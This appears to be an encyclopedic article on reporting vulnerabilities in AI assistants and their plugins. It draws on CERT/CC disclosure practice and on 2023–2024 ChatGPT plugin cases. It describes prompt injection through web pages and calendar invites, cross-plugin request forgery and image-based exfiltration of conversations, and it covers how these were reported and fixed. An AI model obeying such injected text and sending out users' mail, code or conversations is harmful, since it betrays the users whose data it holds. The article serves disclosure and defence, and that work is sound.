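# Reporting vulnerabilities in AI assistants to platform operators and plugin developers

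## How a vulnerability report works and who can fix an AI assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers requests in ordinary language and can also act on them, for instance by searching a user's mail or booking a meeting. Many of these abilities come from extensions, which are add-ons written by outside developers. The platform operator, the company running the assistant, usually lists them in its own store. Since 2023, extensions have been called plugins, GPT Actions, connectors, MCP servers and skills, among other names. Like other software, assistants and their extensions contain vulnerabilities, weaknesses that let someone break a system's security, for example by reading data they should not see.

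An outsider who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell and when. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the vulnerability and publishes once they have had time to act. This is simplest when one company makes the product and can repair it. That is rarely true of an assistant with extensions, because its parts belong to different companies, some of which have never been in contact with each other.

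### From discovery to publication

Much of the vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports for decades. In CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the finder discovers a vulnerability and the reporter passes it on, though one person usually does both. The vendor made or maintains the product, the deployer installs the fix, and a coordinator helps when the others cannot manage alone. The most detailed recent guidance for companies is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK.

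Before testing anything, a careful researcher looks for the organisation's disclosure policy, its published rules for receiving vulnerability reports. Testing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws, and the policy sets out what the company permits. CISA wants policies to allow a wide range of testing methods but to limit researchers to the minimum needed to confirm that a vulnerability exists. Policies typically prohibit copying data, planting malware and knocking a service offline. A good policy also offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. An AI assistant's operator can authorise tests only of its own systems, so its safe harbour does not cover an extension developer's server that the same test touches.

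Some organisations run a bug bounty, a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports. CERT/CC advises researchers who expect payment to check for a bounty before they start work, because inexperienced vendors may read a question about money in the first message as a demand.

The reporter then needs an address, which a website can supply in security.txt, a small text file at a fixed location. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich) makes two fields compulsory, a contact and an expiry date after which nobody should rely on the file. OpenAI's file in November 2025 directed reporters first to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, and then to an email address. It had no expiry date. A security.txt file covers only the exact domain that serves it, not its subdomains. If a small developer's extension runs on a subdomain rented from a cloud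 company, the cloud company's file will not lead to the developer.

After finding an address, the reporter sends a private report containing a summary of the vulnerability, a minimal demonstration and an assessment of the harm it could do. CISA suggests that the company reply within two or three business days and keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. Staff then triage the report by checking whether the problem is real, judging its severity and ranking it against other work. If they confirm the problem, developers write a fix, ideally let the reporter test it, and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product.

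The last steps are public. The vulnerability receives a CVE, a public ID number that everyone can use to refer to it. Only designated organizations, including many large vendors, can issue CVEs. The company also publishes an advisory that tells users the vulnerability exists and what to do about it. CISA recommends that the advisory list the affected versions, the root cause and any sign that attackers have already exploited the vulnerability. The company and the reporter normally agree on the publication date.

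### How long to keep quiet

Reporters and vendors often disagree about that date. The argument for private reporting is that announcing a vulnerability helps attackers more than users until a fix is available. But a vendor under no pressure may take years to fix it.

A disclosure deadline is the date after which the reporter publishes whether or not a fix exists, and it is meant to press the vendor to fix the problem. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets it at 45 days from the initial report. CERT/CC considers this hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would speed up the work. It also rejects waiting until a fix exists because, in its experience, researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication publish on their own to make the vendor act. CERT/CC shortens the deadline when there is evidence of attacks and extends it when the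 problem requires changing an established standard.

Other researchers publish everything at once. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* gives their reasons: customers learn the full extent of the problem, can defend themselves and can demand action, and other researchers can confirm the finding. The point about self-defence has some force for assistants, because a user who hears of a dangerous extension can disconnect it the same day without waiting for a fix. But the user doesn't need a working attack to do that, so a partial disclosure that warns people and withholds the technical details would serve as well.

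### What a coordinator does

Sometimes a vendor stops replying. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* considers such a vendor unresponsive if it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and an agreed publication date has passed or, if no date was set, six weeks have passed since its last reply. The reporter may then bring in a coordinator or publish, preferably after sending the vendor a copy a few days ahead. If the vendor refuses outright to act, CERT/CC considers the reporter's obligation to it finished.

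A reporter who turns to CERT/CC fills in a form, and the centre's analysts check the claim and decide whether to take the case. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, they turn away some valid reports because the severity is low or staff are short. If they accept, they try to reach the vendor themselves and plan a public notice. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact, with some room for negotiation, so a vendor cannot prevent publication by staying silent. A coordinator cannot compel anyone to write a fix, but the publication date gives it leverage.

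Coordinators matter most when many vendors share one problem, and CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two such situations. When several products contain the same faulty component, its maker writes one fix and the other vendors adopt it. But if the vendors each made the same mistake, perhaps because they all followed an unclear protocol, every vendor has to write its own fix. CERT/CC once found similar errors in the encrypted connections of more than 23,000 Android apps and dealt with thousands of vendors. It still considers a 2002 case involving SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, one of the most complex it has coordinated.

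CERT/CC's advice conflicts when a weakness is in a protocol that many assistants share. Its policy allows extra time when a standard has to change, but it also recommends shorter periods of secrecy when many parties are involved, because each additional party makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC has no formula for such a case. It now takes AI cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from July 2026, its experts review flaw reports submitted through a new shared form and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

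### The layers of an assistant

An assistant looks like one product to its user. For someone with a vulnerability to report, it has at least five parts.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates answers and requests to use extensions | The company that trained it |
| Platform | Runs the conversation, holds permissions, asks for confirmation, lists extensions | The platform operator, often the same company |
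| Protocol | Fixes the format in which assistants and extensions exchange requests and results | The protocol's authors |
| Extension | Describes to the assistant what it offers, often in a manifest (a file with its name, functions and contact address) | The extension developer, though the operator can remove it from the store |
| The extension's own server | Does the actual work, such as fetching calendar entries | The extension developer, sometimes with a hosting company |

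Some extensions don't have all of this. A skill, for example, is a folder of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to perform a task, and it may not involve a server.

The most prominent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. In the current MCP specification (2026), the assistant application is the host, and it creates a separate client to connect to each server. A calendar server and a mail server therefore have no direct connection through MCP, and anything that passes between them goes through the assistant.

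### Prompt injection and an invented case

That arrangement would keep extensions well apart if the assistant could reliably tell data from instructions, but it can't. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in content the assistant reads, which the assistant then obeys as if the user had written it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel's web page, and the page contains a sentence telling AI systems to call this hotel the best in the city. If the assistant obeys that sentence in its summary, the hotel has injected a prompt. The model received the user's request and the page as the same kind of text, and it followed both.

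Extensions can make a vulnerability more harmful. For example, a user might connect a calendar extension and a mail extension, from two different developers, to one assistant. A stranger sends the user a meeting invitation whose description contains text aimed at the assistant. When the user asks what is on tomorrow, the calendar extension returns the day's entries, including the description, and the model treats the stranger's text as a request from the user. It gathers some private correspondence and has the mail extension send it to the stranger. Both extensions worked as their developers intended, because the calendar extension returned what was in the calendar and the mail extension sent a message at the request of an authorised account.

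The operator has the most options for fixing this. It can require the user to approve any message to an unfamiliar address, or block outgoing messages in a conversation where the assistant has just read text from outsiders. If the operator also trains the model, it can train the model to resist instructions in such text. Removing one of the extensions from the store would protect users quickly but would not fix the vulnerability. The calendar developer could leave out descriptions from unknown senders, or label them. The mail developer could have its extension save a draft for the user to send.

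The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol could give all extensions a standard way to mark text as untrusted. The project's *Security Charter*, the founding document of its security group, refers to an existing proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations. But such labels have no effect until operators build assistants that act on them.

Each of these repairs protects a different set of people. The operator's confirmation step protects only people who use that assistant, whichever calendar they have, while the calendar developer's change protects only its own customers, whichever assistant they use. A reporter who wants everyone protected has to report the finding to the operator, both developers and the protocol's authors.

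Each recipient can also argue, with some justification, that the others are responsible. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Policy* covers vulnerabilities caused by flaws in the specification or in the official software kits for building on it, and a calendar server that passes on a stranger's text doesn't clearly involve either kind of flaw. An individual draft submitted in June 2026 to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, described the MCP specification as having no binding security requirements. If that is right, the reporter can't cite a rule that any of the recipients has broken.

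CERT/CC's advice for reports that fall outside a programme's scope would resolve much of this. A vendor that can fix the problem should treat the report as if it were in scope, and one that cannot should redirect the reporter or contact the responsible party itself. Current practice in AI falls well short of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, which include vulnerabilities as well as unsafe or unwanted behaviour. It found that recipients do not pass reports on to other groups by default. Researchers whose findings involved several developers had asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues where to report, and often the only option was to file with several systems, each with its own form.

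### Two differences from ordinary software

Most ordinary bugs recur whenever someone repeats the same steps. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same invitation may trigger the leak on one run and not on the next. If an injection works in three attempts out of ten, a triage reviewer who tries it once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and even five attempts will all fail about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). An honest reviewer could therefore close a valid report as impossible to reproduce.

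The same arithmetic applies to checking a fix. If the operator has only cut the success rate to one in a hundred, ten attempts to reproduce the problem will all fail about 90 per cent of the time, and the reporter may well conclude it is gone. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts as well as the result, and identifies the exact system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version and the access channel, because people reach a model like Claude through its website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the reporting systems in the survey collect the model's name but leave the version and access channel to free text, if they collect them at all.

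The other difference is how a fix reaches users. With installed software, people stay exposed until they update. A company that hosts its own service is both vendor and deployer, in CERT/CC's terms, and can change the service for everyone in an afternoon. This makes users safer, but it also means that the reporter's demonstration can stop working overnight without explanation, and that users may never learn there was a problem. CISA tells suppliers to avoid silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it. The traditional objection to silent fixes is that customers are slower to install an update when nobody has told them why it matters. Users of a hosted assistant have no update to install, but anyone whose mail leaked before the fix still needs to know.

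Extension developers can also change a hosted server after the operator or the user has approved it, which creates a security risk. The MCP security group lists how to handle such changes as an open question. MCP servers can also run as programs on the user's own computer, where a fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

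## The first reports on ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to early 2024

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. Expedia, Slack, Zapier and nine other companies wrote the first ones, and by early June the store listed 268. Within a year, researchers had reported security problems in plugins and in the way ChatGPT handled them. The responses depended partly on who could fix the problem and partly on whether OpenAI regarded it as a security problem.

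### How plugins worked

A plugin ran on its developer's own server. The developer gave OpenAI a manifest and a specification of the requests the server would accept. The sample manifest OpenAI published at launch had fields for a contact email address and a page of legal information, so a researcher who found a problem could in principle contact the developer.

Once a user had enabled a plugin, ChatGPT loaded its description into the conversation. When a request seemed to match the description, the model selected the plugin and the data to send it, then rewrote the server's response for the user. Users rarely dealt with a plugin directly except to log in. The fullest account of this arrangement is *LLM Platform Security* (2023) by Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, computer scientists at Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Washington.

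All the plugins a user had enabled worked in the same conversation, so ChatGPT could book a flight with one and a hotel with another. But a prompt injection that arrived through one plugin could also trigger another, as in the invented calendar case.

OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them. It required encrypted connections and a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data, and it said it would remove plugins that changed after approval. Its reviewers looked at the manifest and the specification but not the code, which stayed on the developer's server. According to Iqbal and colleagues, one person reviewed every published plugin.

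OpenAI knew of the main danger before launch. Its red team, the people it had asked to attack the system, had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received. OpenAI said it was designing restrictions based on these findings and releasing plugins gradually because of them.

### Johann Rehberger's reports

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated on his blog, Embrace The Red, that a web page could steal a ChatGPT user's email. When the user had ChatGPT open the page with a browsing plugin, text on the page caused ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through a plugin from the automation company Zapier and send a summary to an outside server. Simon Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of a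 prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Rehberger named this type of flaw Cross Plugin Request Forgery. It is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing authority it legitimately holds. ChatGPT had the user's permission to read the mail, and Zapier's server received an authorised request.

Zapier promptly fixed its plugin by requiring users to confirm each request while logged in. Without the login requirement, an attacker could have made ChatGPT open the confirmation link without the user, according to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*.

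Zapier's fix protected only its own customers. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif asked what OpenAI was doing about the flaw and what plugin developers could do in the meantime. Saif thought Zapier's fix made the product worse to use. Developers who copied it would have had safer plugins than their competitors, but users would have found them more annoying.

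Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem once, inside ChatGPT. He argued that, by default, one plugin should not be able to trigger another, especially one that could do serious damage, and that users should see which plugin was about to run and what data it would receive. He also proposed a security contract specifying which attacks each party had to prevent. At the time, developers had little or no guidance on which attacks ChatGPT would stop and which they had to prevent themselves.

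OpenAI added a rule that it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user to confirm. Rehberger doubted that anyone was enforcing it. Of the 445 approved plugins he counted, 51 used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another. He tested a few of these and found more that were vulnerable. One of them, Chat with Code, worked with GitHub, a site where programmers store source code. Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could use the plugin to make all of a user's private code public.

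By then he had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times, with little or no response. He had also been writing privately to plugin developers. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* that some never answered and that some of the web addresses they had supplied did not work. OpenAI was adding plugins so fast that he no longer thought it was practical to report to each developer.

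The Chat with Code case suggests that publicity worked better. A Reddit user posted that ChatGPT had, apparently by accident, created an entry on GitHub while the plugin was enabled. The discussion reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and a few hours later OpenAI removed the plugin for failing to ask for confirmation. This protected its users, but Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* notes that other plugins remained vulnerable, and Rehberger called the problem systemic.

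He had also reported a flaw in ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT could display images from any website, and requesting an image sends information to the site that hosts it. An injected instruction could therefore make ChatGPT send a user's conversation to an attacker through an image request. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* credits Roman Samoilenko with finding this leak first, in late March 2023. Rehberger found it independently within weeks, so an attacker might well have found it too.

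Rehberger reported the leak on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI marked it "won't fix". In September he sent OpenAI a draft describing a version that used plugins to leak more data. According to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, he received only an automated response.

SecurityWeek reported that on 12 December Rehberger published a demonstration in which a custom version of ChatGPT used the same leak to steal passwords. A little over a week later, more than eight months after his report, OpenAI introduced a partial fix. ChatGPT's web version began checking an image's address before displaying it. Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own site, and nine passed the check. The iPhone app did not have the check. Rehberger nevertheless welcomed the fix as a step in the right direction in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, published on Embrace The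 Red.

### The disclosure by Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner

While Rehberger was building demonstrations, Iqbal and colleagues were examining the plugin store. They downloaded the manifests and specifications of all 268 plugins available on 6 June 2023, read them for signs that a plugin could harm someone, and tried the suspicious plugins in ChatGPT. They found 27 plugins with features that could help someone take over a user's account at another service, and 35 that could collect excessive personal data. They called these findings risks because they could not tell whether the developers meant harm, and some might have been bugs or careless design.

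The AMZPRO plugin helped users write product descriptions for Amazon. The plugin's own description told ChatGPT to reply only in English, and ChatGPT did so for the whole session, even when the user wrote in Urdu and never used the plugin. AMZPRO's developer could have deleted the instruction, but only OpenAI could have prevented an idle plugin from influencing the rest of the conversation.

In the study's appendix on ethics, the researchers explain that they used two traditions of moral philosophy to decide what to test and whom to tell. They considered the results of their actions, as in consequentialism, and their duties and other people's rights, as in deontology.

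The researchers first considered whether to develop and share a list of possible attacks at all. They decided on consequentialist grounds that they should, because developers and researchers could use it to discuss defences, while attackers might already be working on the same ideas in secret. They justified testing the list against ChatGPT in much the same way, since the testing improved the list and revealed actual risks without attacking anyone. They studied what existing plugins could do if their developers were malicious.

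They also considered testing OpenAI's review process directly by publishing a potentially malicious plugin of their own, perhaps one that collected private information but never used it. They decided against it because they might have harmed users by accident, even with precautions. They also expected to learn less from it, since OpenAI was already known to have only one reviewer.

OpenAI prohibited plugins from putting instructions for ChatGPT in their responses, but the researchers found several plugins in the store that did this. One plugin asked users for money, which OpenAI also prohibited at the time. These cases were enough to show that OpenAI wasn't enforcing its rules consistently, although a test plugin might have shown what a determined attacker could get past the reviewer.

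The researchers could not decide how to disclose the findings by weighing consequences, because nobody could predict how language models or attackers would develop. They found a clearer answer in rights, reasoning that the people running OpenAI had a right to learn of the findings and have a chance to respond before publication. They therefore sent OpenAI the findings first. This reasoning establishes who should be told first, but not how long they should have to respond. CERT/CC sets that deadline at 45 days.

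The case for telling plugin developers was less obvious, because the researchers had not looked for vulnerabilities in particular plugins. They had used the plugins only as evidence of what a malicious plugin could do. They still concluded that developers had a right to know what the study said about their products, and wrote to them as well.

OpenAI thanked the researchers and replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform, and that OpenAI should take them seriously. At OpenAI's request, they also used a separate form to report problems with the model itself, such as invented answers and ignored instructions, so that OpenAI's own researchers could address them.

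OpenAI had some grounds for its reply. Many of the findings concerned what a plugin might do if someone malicious controlled it, and a plugin that openly asks for a password is not a vulnerability in ChatGPT in the usual sense. But the reply addressed only the platform, although most of the people at risk were users. Requiring model problems to be reported elsewhere also makes it harder to report a prompt injection that crosses plugins, because the harm occurs when the model follows the injected instructions and the platform's permissions let it act on them.

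When Iqbal and colleagues wrote to the plugin developers, they learned that at least one had already reported the problem to OpenAI, because OpenAI could fix it and the developer could not. OpenAI had not fixed it. The researchers don't identify the developer or the problem, so outsiders can't judge how serious it was or whether OpenAI had a reason to wait.

They proposed several remedies, nearly all of which only a platform operator could carry out. OpenAI could host the plugins' code itself, so developers could not change it without a review. It could introduce permissions like those on a phone. It could also run each plugin in isolation and define exactly what information passes between them, as web browsers do with websites.

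### Salt Labs and the login flaws

Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, had a much easier time. In March 2024 Aviad Carmel's *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* described three flaws, all in how ChatGPT or its plugins used OAuth. When a user connects a plugin through OAuth, the plugin's website issues a secret code that ChatGPT uses to act for that user. Each flaw let an attacker obtain a user's code or substitute the attacker's own.

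The first vulnerability was in ChatGPT's plugin installation process, which did not properly check that the user who completed an installation had also started it. An attacker could therefore install a plugin on the account of anyone who clicked a link, and then receive that person's messages. Salt Labs discovered the vulnerability on 25 June 2023 and gave OpenAI the details on 10 July, and OpenAI fixed it.

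The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework for building plugins. Its server issued codes without checking who was asking for them. Through AskTheCode, a plugin built with PluginLab, an attacker could have read a victim's private code on GitHub without the victim clicking anything. The flaw affected dozens of plugins. Salt Labs reported it in September 2023, and PluginLab fixed its framework.

The third vulnerability was in OAuth redirection. Some plugins did not check the address they sent the authorization code to, so an attacker who got a victim to click a link could have the code sent to a different address. Salt Labs used a Kesem AI plugin as its example and notified the company in September 2023. Kesem AI fixed its plugin, but Carmel had found the same mistake in several others. A later survey of 1,038 plugins also found severe authentication flaws.

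Nobody has published the exact dates of the repairs. According to Carmel's timeline, all three companies had finished by 27 February 2024, when Salt Labs sent them a draft of the post it published on 13 March. OpenAI therefore took at most 232 days. Salt Security (2024) described all the fixes as quick and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, but SecurityWeek reported only that the patches came in the months after the reports. The description of the fixes as quick is best supported for PluginLab, which Carmel singled out for its speed. PluginLab also told its users about the problem, avoiding the kind of silent fix that CISA warns against.

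### Which flaws had an owner

| Problem | Recipient of the report | Who could fix it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email theft through Zapier's plugin | Zapier and OpenAI | Zapier for its own plugin, OpenAI for all plugins | Zapier added a confirmation step |
| Chat with Code acting without confirmation | OpenAI, about this type of flaw | The developer or OpenAI | OpenAI removed the plugin after public discussion |
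| Data leak through images | OpenAI, April 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI declined, then partly fixed it in December 2023 |
| Risks found by Iqbal and colleagues | OpenAI and plugin developers | Mostly OpenAI | OpenAI saw no security risk to the platform |
| Plugin installation | OpenAI, July 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI fixed it by February 2024 |
| PluginLab logins | PluginLab, September 2023 | PluginLab | PluginLab fixed it by February 2024 |
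| OAuth redirection | Kesem AI, September 2023 | Each affected developer | Kesem AI fixed its plugin by February 2024 |

Reports went best when one company had made a recognisable mistake in its own code. The clearest example is PluginLab, which protected the users of dozens of plugins with one repair to its framework. But every developer who had made the OAuth redirection mistake had to correct it separately. OpenAI could not correct it for them but could warn them, so Carmel asked it to add a sentence about the danger to its developer instructions, which explained how to set up OAuth but did not focus on security.

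OpenAI could have protected all users from Cross Plugin Request Forgery, but it had told plugin developers to ask users to confirm actions. Many developers did not, and OpenAI kept listing their plugins.

OpenAI didn't always accept a report readily, even when only it could fix the flaw. It first declined to fix the image leak, which was in ChatGPT's own interface, but accepted the report of the installation flaw. The most likely explanation is that the installation flaw was an OAuth error, which was a familiar kind of problem. In TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*, the analyst Daniel Kennedy described redirect manipulation as well known, and engineers knew how to repair it. The image leak depended on prompt injection, which nobody knew how to prevent and which was easy to dismiss in 2023 as odd behaviour by the model. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference,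 though, and it may have been partly due to who reported each flaw, since Salt Labs is part of a security company and Rehberger was reporting as an individual.

### Whose responsibility plugins were

In its terms of use dated 14 March 2023, OpenAI (2023) left third-party products to their own terms and disclaimed responsibility for them. That August, in its business terms, OpenAI (2023) excluded third-party offerings from its definition of the services it provided. In *Plugin development and Legal implications*, Nico, who was about to submit a plugin, asked other developers for a legal disclaimer to use. Nico thought the indemnification and liability clause in the plugin terms made clear who was accountable. In its more recent terms for apps, OpenAI makes developers responsible for the security of their own programming interface.

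This division makes practical sense. OpenAI did not run PluginLab's server and could not have repaired it. Users chose which plugins to enable and which accounts to connect. Developers can also tell more easily than OpenAI which requests are dangerous, since looking up a flight and deleting a customer's files may look much alike from outside the plugin. Plugins were also still in beta, which even Rehberger thought was a fair excuse for some of their faults.

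Rehberger replied that OpenAI had offloaded the risks onto developers and users when it should have dealt with them in the platform. This seems right for Cross Plugin Request Forgery. When a plugin's server received a valid request from ChatGPT, the developer could not tell whether the user or a web page had prompted it. ChatGPT had the whole conversation, chose the plugin and sent the data. Making developers liable by contract would not give them the information they needed to prevent the damage.

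OpenAI's next product suggests that the company could have done more in the platform. In November 2023 it introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT whose Actions connected to outside services much as plugins had. ChatGPT now warned users whenever it was about to send data to a third party. Carmel considered this a major improvement that dealt with most of the problems in his post, although Salt Labs had already found vulnerabilities in GPTs too. According to a report carried by Vulners, a vulnerability database, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them from 19 March 2024, six days after Salt Labs published.

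## Dead links and missing contacts in the ChatGPT stores, 2023 to 2025

Rehberger could not reach some of the plugin developers he wrote to in 2023. Researchers have since surveyed the ChatGPT stores to see how common such problems were. They mostly tested web pages, but to report a vulnerability, people usually need an email inbox that somebody reads.

### What a reporter had to go on

A plugin's manifest gave someone reporting a vulnerability three ways to find the developer: a contact email address, a link to a legal page such as a privacy policy, and the domain that hosted the plugin. According to *OpenAI API*, a copy of OpenAI's 2023 documentation on a Korean blog, the legal page had to be on the plugin's main domain, and the email address was supposed to use the same domain. When it did, the reporter could be fairly confident that the address belonged to the people who ran the plugin.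 But a developer who stopped paying for the domain would lose the website, the legal page and the mailbox at once.

None of these was a security contact. Microsoft's own specification for plugin manifests (2023) described the email field as a contact for safety and moderation, support, and deactivation. A vulnerability report sent to such an address would probably be mixed in with ordinary support requests, which CISA advises against.

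Some developers were also inexperienced. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *What "legal" page have to contain?*, a hobbyist building a plugin did not know what to put on the page. One reply suggested having ChatGPT write it and including at least a way to get in touch. The developer had already supplied a real email address, so a reporter could probably have reached them even if the legal page had been useless.

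The leads can fail in several ways, and some failures leave a reporter more to work with than others.

| Failure | What the reporter finds | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Dead page | An error message or no response | The email address, unless it was on the same lapsed domain |
| Placeholder | A sample address that the developer never replaced | The domain that hosts the extension |
| Unrelated page | A home page, a portfolio or another company's policy | Contact details on the page, if it belongs to the developer |
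| Shared host | A document on a service such as Google Drive or GitHub | The account that owns the document |
| Mismatch | Different names or links in the store and the manifest | Either link, once the reporter has worked out which is current |

Developers can easily leave placeholders in a manifest by mistake. The sample manifest in Witivio's developer guide, *Plugin Creation Process*, has dummy entries for the email address and the legal page, and a developer who copies it has to remember to change them.

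### The survey of 1,038 plugins

Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough check of the plugin store in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*. After OpenAI stopped accepting new plugins in November 2023, they monitored the store until it closed the following April and collected the details of 1,038 plugins. They also built their own plugin to learn how ChatGPT communicated with a developer's server. They then tested whether outsiders could read each plugin's manifest, whether the manifest matched the store listing, and whether the plugin's server answered requests that had not come from ChatGPT.

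OpenAI required every plugin to keep its manifest at the same location on its domain. The researchers took each plugin's legal link from the store, looked for the manifest on that site, and found 368. Of the other attempts, 518 produced server errors, 104 led to a page that was not a manifest, and 16 timed out, although three of those 16 sites responded when someone visited them by hand. Another 25 plugins kept their legal pages on Google Drive or GitHub, so the researchers could not use the link to locate the manifest. These published counts add up to 1,031, seven short of the total.

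The true number of readable manifests was probably higher. OpenAI's rule allowed the legal page and the manifest to be on different subdomains, and the researchers checked only the legal page's subdomain.

Yan and colleagues counted a readable manifest as a leak because OpenAI did not want users to see a plugin's interface details and authentication settings. They reasonably recommended that developers restrict access to the file. But the manifest also contains the contact address, so developers who restrict access should publish a security contact elsewhere.

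The researchers compared the 368 manifests with the store listings and found inconsistencies in 69, nearly one in five. Names differed for 34 plugins, descriptions for eight and legal links for 27. The researchers used software to score how similar the names and descriptions were, but required links to match exactly. The store listed plugins alphabetically, so some developers may have added an "A" or two to a name to move up the list. Others may have forgotten to update one of the versions. The differing links matter most to someone reporting a vulnerability. They also mean that OpenAI may have received a different legal page from the one it showed users.

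The most serious finding was that 173 plugins, about half of those the researchers could test, had broken access control, meaning that their servers didn't properly check whether the sender of a request was entitled to an answer. Of these, 141 required no login beyond the user's ChatGPT account, and their servers gave usable data to anyone. Another 24 were supposed to require a further login but answered without it. The remaining eight answered when the researchers included an access token, a secret that works like a password, which they had found in the manifest.

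Some of these cases were more dangerous than others. A server that provides weather forecasts may not need to restrict access, and some of the 141 may have been like that. Yan and colleagues discuss three possible consequences: attackers could overload a server, other businesses could use a service without permission, and someone could copy a plugin to trick its users. The first two would mostly hurt the developers, which gave them good reason to want to know about the problem.

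The researchers checked the legal links of all 1,038 plugins. They could not open 271 of the links, and another 118 led to pages with no legal content, mostly company websites but also GitHub repositories and personal portfolios. This left 37 per cent of the plugins without a usable legal page. A program fetched each page and searched it for terms such as "data protection", and two people with legal expertise then reviewed the results. Some of the 271 links may have worked in an ordinary browser, as three of the manifest sites did.

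Yan and colleagues did not test whether anyone would answer at the email addresses, so a dead legal link does not prove that a security contact was dead too. A developer with a broken privacy link might still have replied to a report, and good terms of service did not guarantee a reply. Some of the 118 unrelated pages may have been more useful to a reporter than a legal document, since company home pages often have contact details. The broken links are better evidence about OpenAI's oversight, since OpenAI required the page but, according to the researchers, neither specified nor reviewed its contents.

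OpenAI does not seem to have enforced its domain rule strictly either. The 25 legal pages on Google Drive and GitHub apparently broke it, and so did the Gmail contact addresses of nine plugins with broken access control. It is harder for a reporter to confirm who owns a Gmail address, but the address keeps working after the developer abandons the plugin's domain.

### What happened to the report

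Yan and colleagues reported all their findings to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, with steps for reproducing the problems, test cases and recommended fixes that involved the plugin developers. OpenAI's security team acknowledged the findings but ruled them out of scope. When the researchers published, they did not know whether OpenAI had passed anything on to the developers.

The ruling was defensible, since OpenAI did not run the servers. But OpenAI had received a contact address with each manifest, so it was better placed than the researchers to alert every affected developer, which is roughly what CERT/CC advises.

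Yan and colleagues did not write to the developers, because there were so many, although Iqbal and colleagues had done so in their smaller study. They could at least have made a start, since they had collected email addresses from the store and the vulnerable plugins were concentrated among a few companies. Addresses at MixerBox's domain accounted for 18 of the 173, and three other commercial domains accounted for ten, four and three. Four messages might have reached the people responsible for these 35 plugins, a fifth of the total.

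While they waited for OpenAI's answer, the researchers repeated their tests on 9 April 2024, the last day the plugin store was available.

| Problem | First check | 9 April 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could read the manifest | 368 | 282 | −23.4% |
| Store and manifest did not match | 69 | 61 | −11.6% |
| Server answered, with no further login required | 141 | 89 | −36.9% |
| Server answered despite requiring a further login | 24 | 17 | −29.2% |
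| Server accepted a token from the manifest | 8 | 5 | −37.5% |

Yan and colleagues called these changes partial resolutions and elsewhere credited OpenAI with efforts to improve. The figures are weak evidence of repairs. OpenAI had been winding plugins down since 19 March, so developers had little reason to keep paying for the servers. An outside tester cannot tell whether a manifest vanished because its developer shut down the server or because the developer protected the file. Some servers had also returned an error on one attempt and data on another in the first round of tests.

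Once a manifest disappears, it can't be compared with the store listing, so a mismatch can drop off the list without anyone correcting a name or a link. If the 69 inconsistent manifests had disappeared at the same rate as the rest, about 16 would have dropped off this way, but only eight did. Tracking plugins with no reported problems as well would have helped. If those had gone offline just as often, the report to OpenAI probably made little difference.

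Closing the store also left some vulnerable servers running. The researchers compared plugin names and icons with an index of GPTs and found that 417 of the 1,038 plugins were still available as GPTs. They sent the same requests to some of the old plugin servers and to the corresponding GPTs, and got essentially identical results. They concluded that both used the same servers, 41 of which still answered requests from outside ChatGPT.

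### Privacy links in GPT Actions

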